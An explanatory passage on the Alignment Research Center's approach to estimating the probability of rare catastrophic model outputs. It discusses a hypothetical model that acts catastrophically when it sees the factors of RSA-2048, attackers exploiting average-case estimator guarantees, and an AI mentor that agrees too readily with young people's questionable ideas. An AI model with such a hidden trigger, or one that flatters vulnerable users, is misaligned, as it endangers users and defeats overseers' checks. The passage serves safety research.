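ARC's hard case is a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number whose factors nobody has published. If the input is a uniformly random pair of 1,024-bit numbers, only the two orderings of the factors trigger the model, so the output probability is $2^{-2047}$. The explanation is short and the estimate is exact, but neither helps once someone publishes the factors. ARC therefore wants $D$ to include distributions that nobody can sample from. One could define $D$ as the pair of factors without knowing them, and an estimator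 that matched the multiplication in $D$ to the one in the network could return 1. The search would still have to find that $D$.

The principle's guarantee holds only on average over contexts, which an attacker can also exploit. With 100 context bits, each context has a weight of $2^{-100}$ in the average, so the estimator can be completely wrong about the one the attacker chooses.

Even without an attacker, developers have to learn about real inputs from data. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, since developers can't learn how often people ask for homework help by analysing a model. It thinks sampling is a safe way to learn about inputs because nothing has optimised the world to deceive us, but that the model itself needs mechanistic analysis. In its simplest example, the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Developers estimate the mean from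 samples, then calculate the network's average output over the fitted distribution.

This can work very well for rare outputs if the curve has the right shape. Suppose a network fails when its input exceeds 6, and the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The failure probability is about $10^{-9}$, and 10,000 samples determine the mean precisely enough to estimate that probability within about 6%. But suppose one input in a million comes from a second normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3. The true failure probability is then about 24 times as high, and 10,000 samples would most likely include none from the second distribution.

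### Harm that no single output causes

The test $C$ in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) set-up evaluates one output at a time. A commenter on ARC's post argued that a network will either consistently avoid catastrophic outputs or be harmful so consistently that blaming one output makes no sense. The commenter gave the example of an AI system that young people treat as a mentor and that agrees too much with their questionable ideas.

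Harm of this kind is frequent, so ordinary sampling would reveal it if $C$ could recognise it. The difficulty is writing the test, and better estimates of rare outputs would not help with that. To cover harm that instead builds up from a rare combination of outputs, $C$ could judge a whole history, and the Alignment Research Center does consider scoring "states of the world" instead of single outputs. But if a system answers a billion queries a day, a year-long history contains 365 billion answers, so sampling one would take as much computation as a year of use. The estimate would also need a model of how people respond to the answers, which nobody can deduce from the network's weights.
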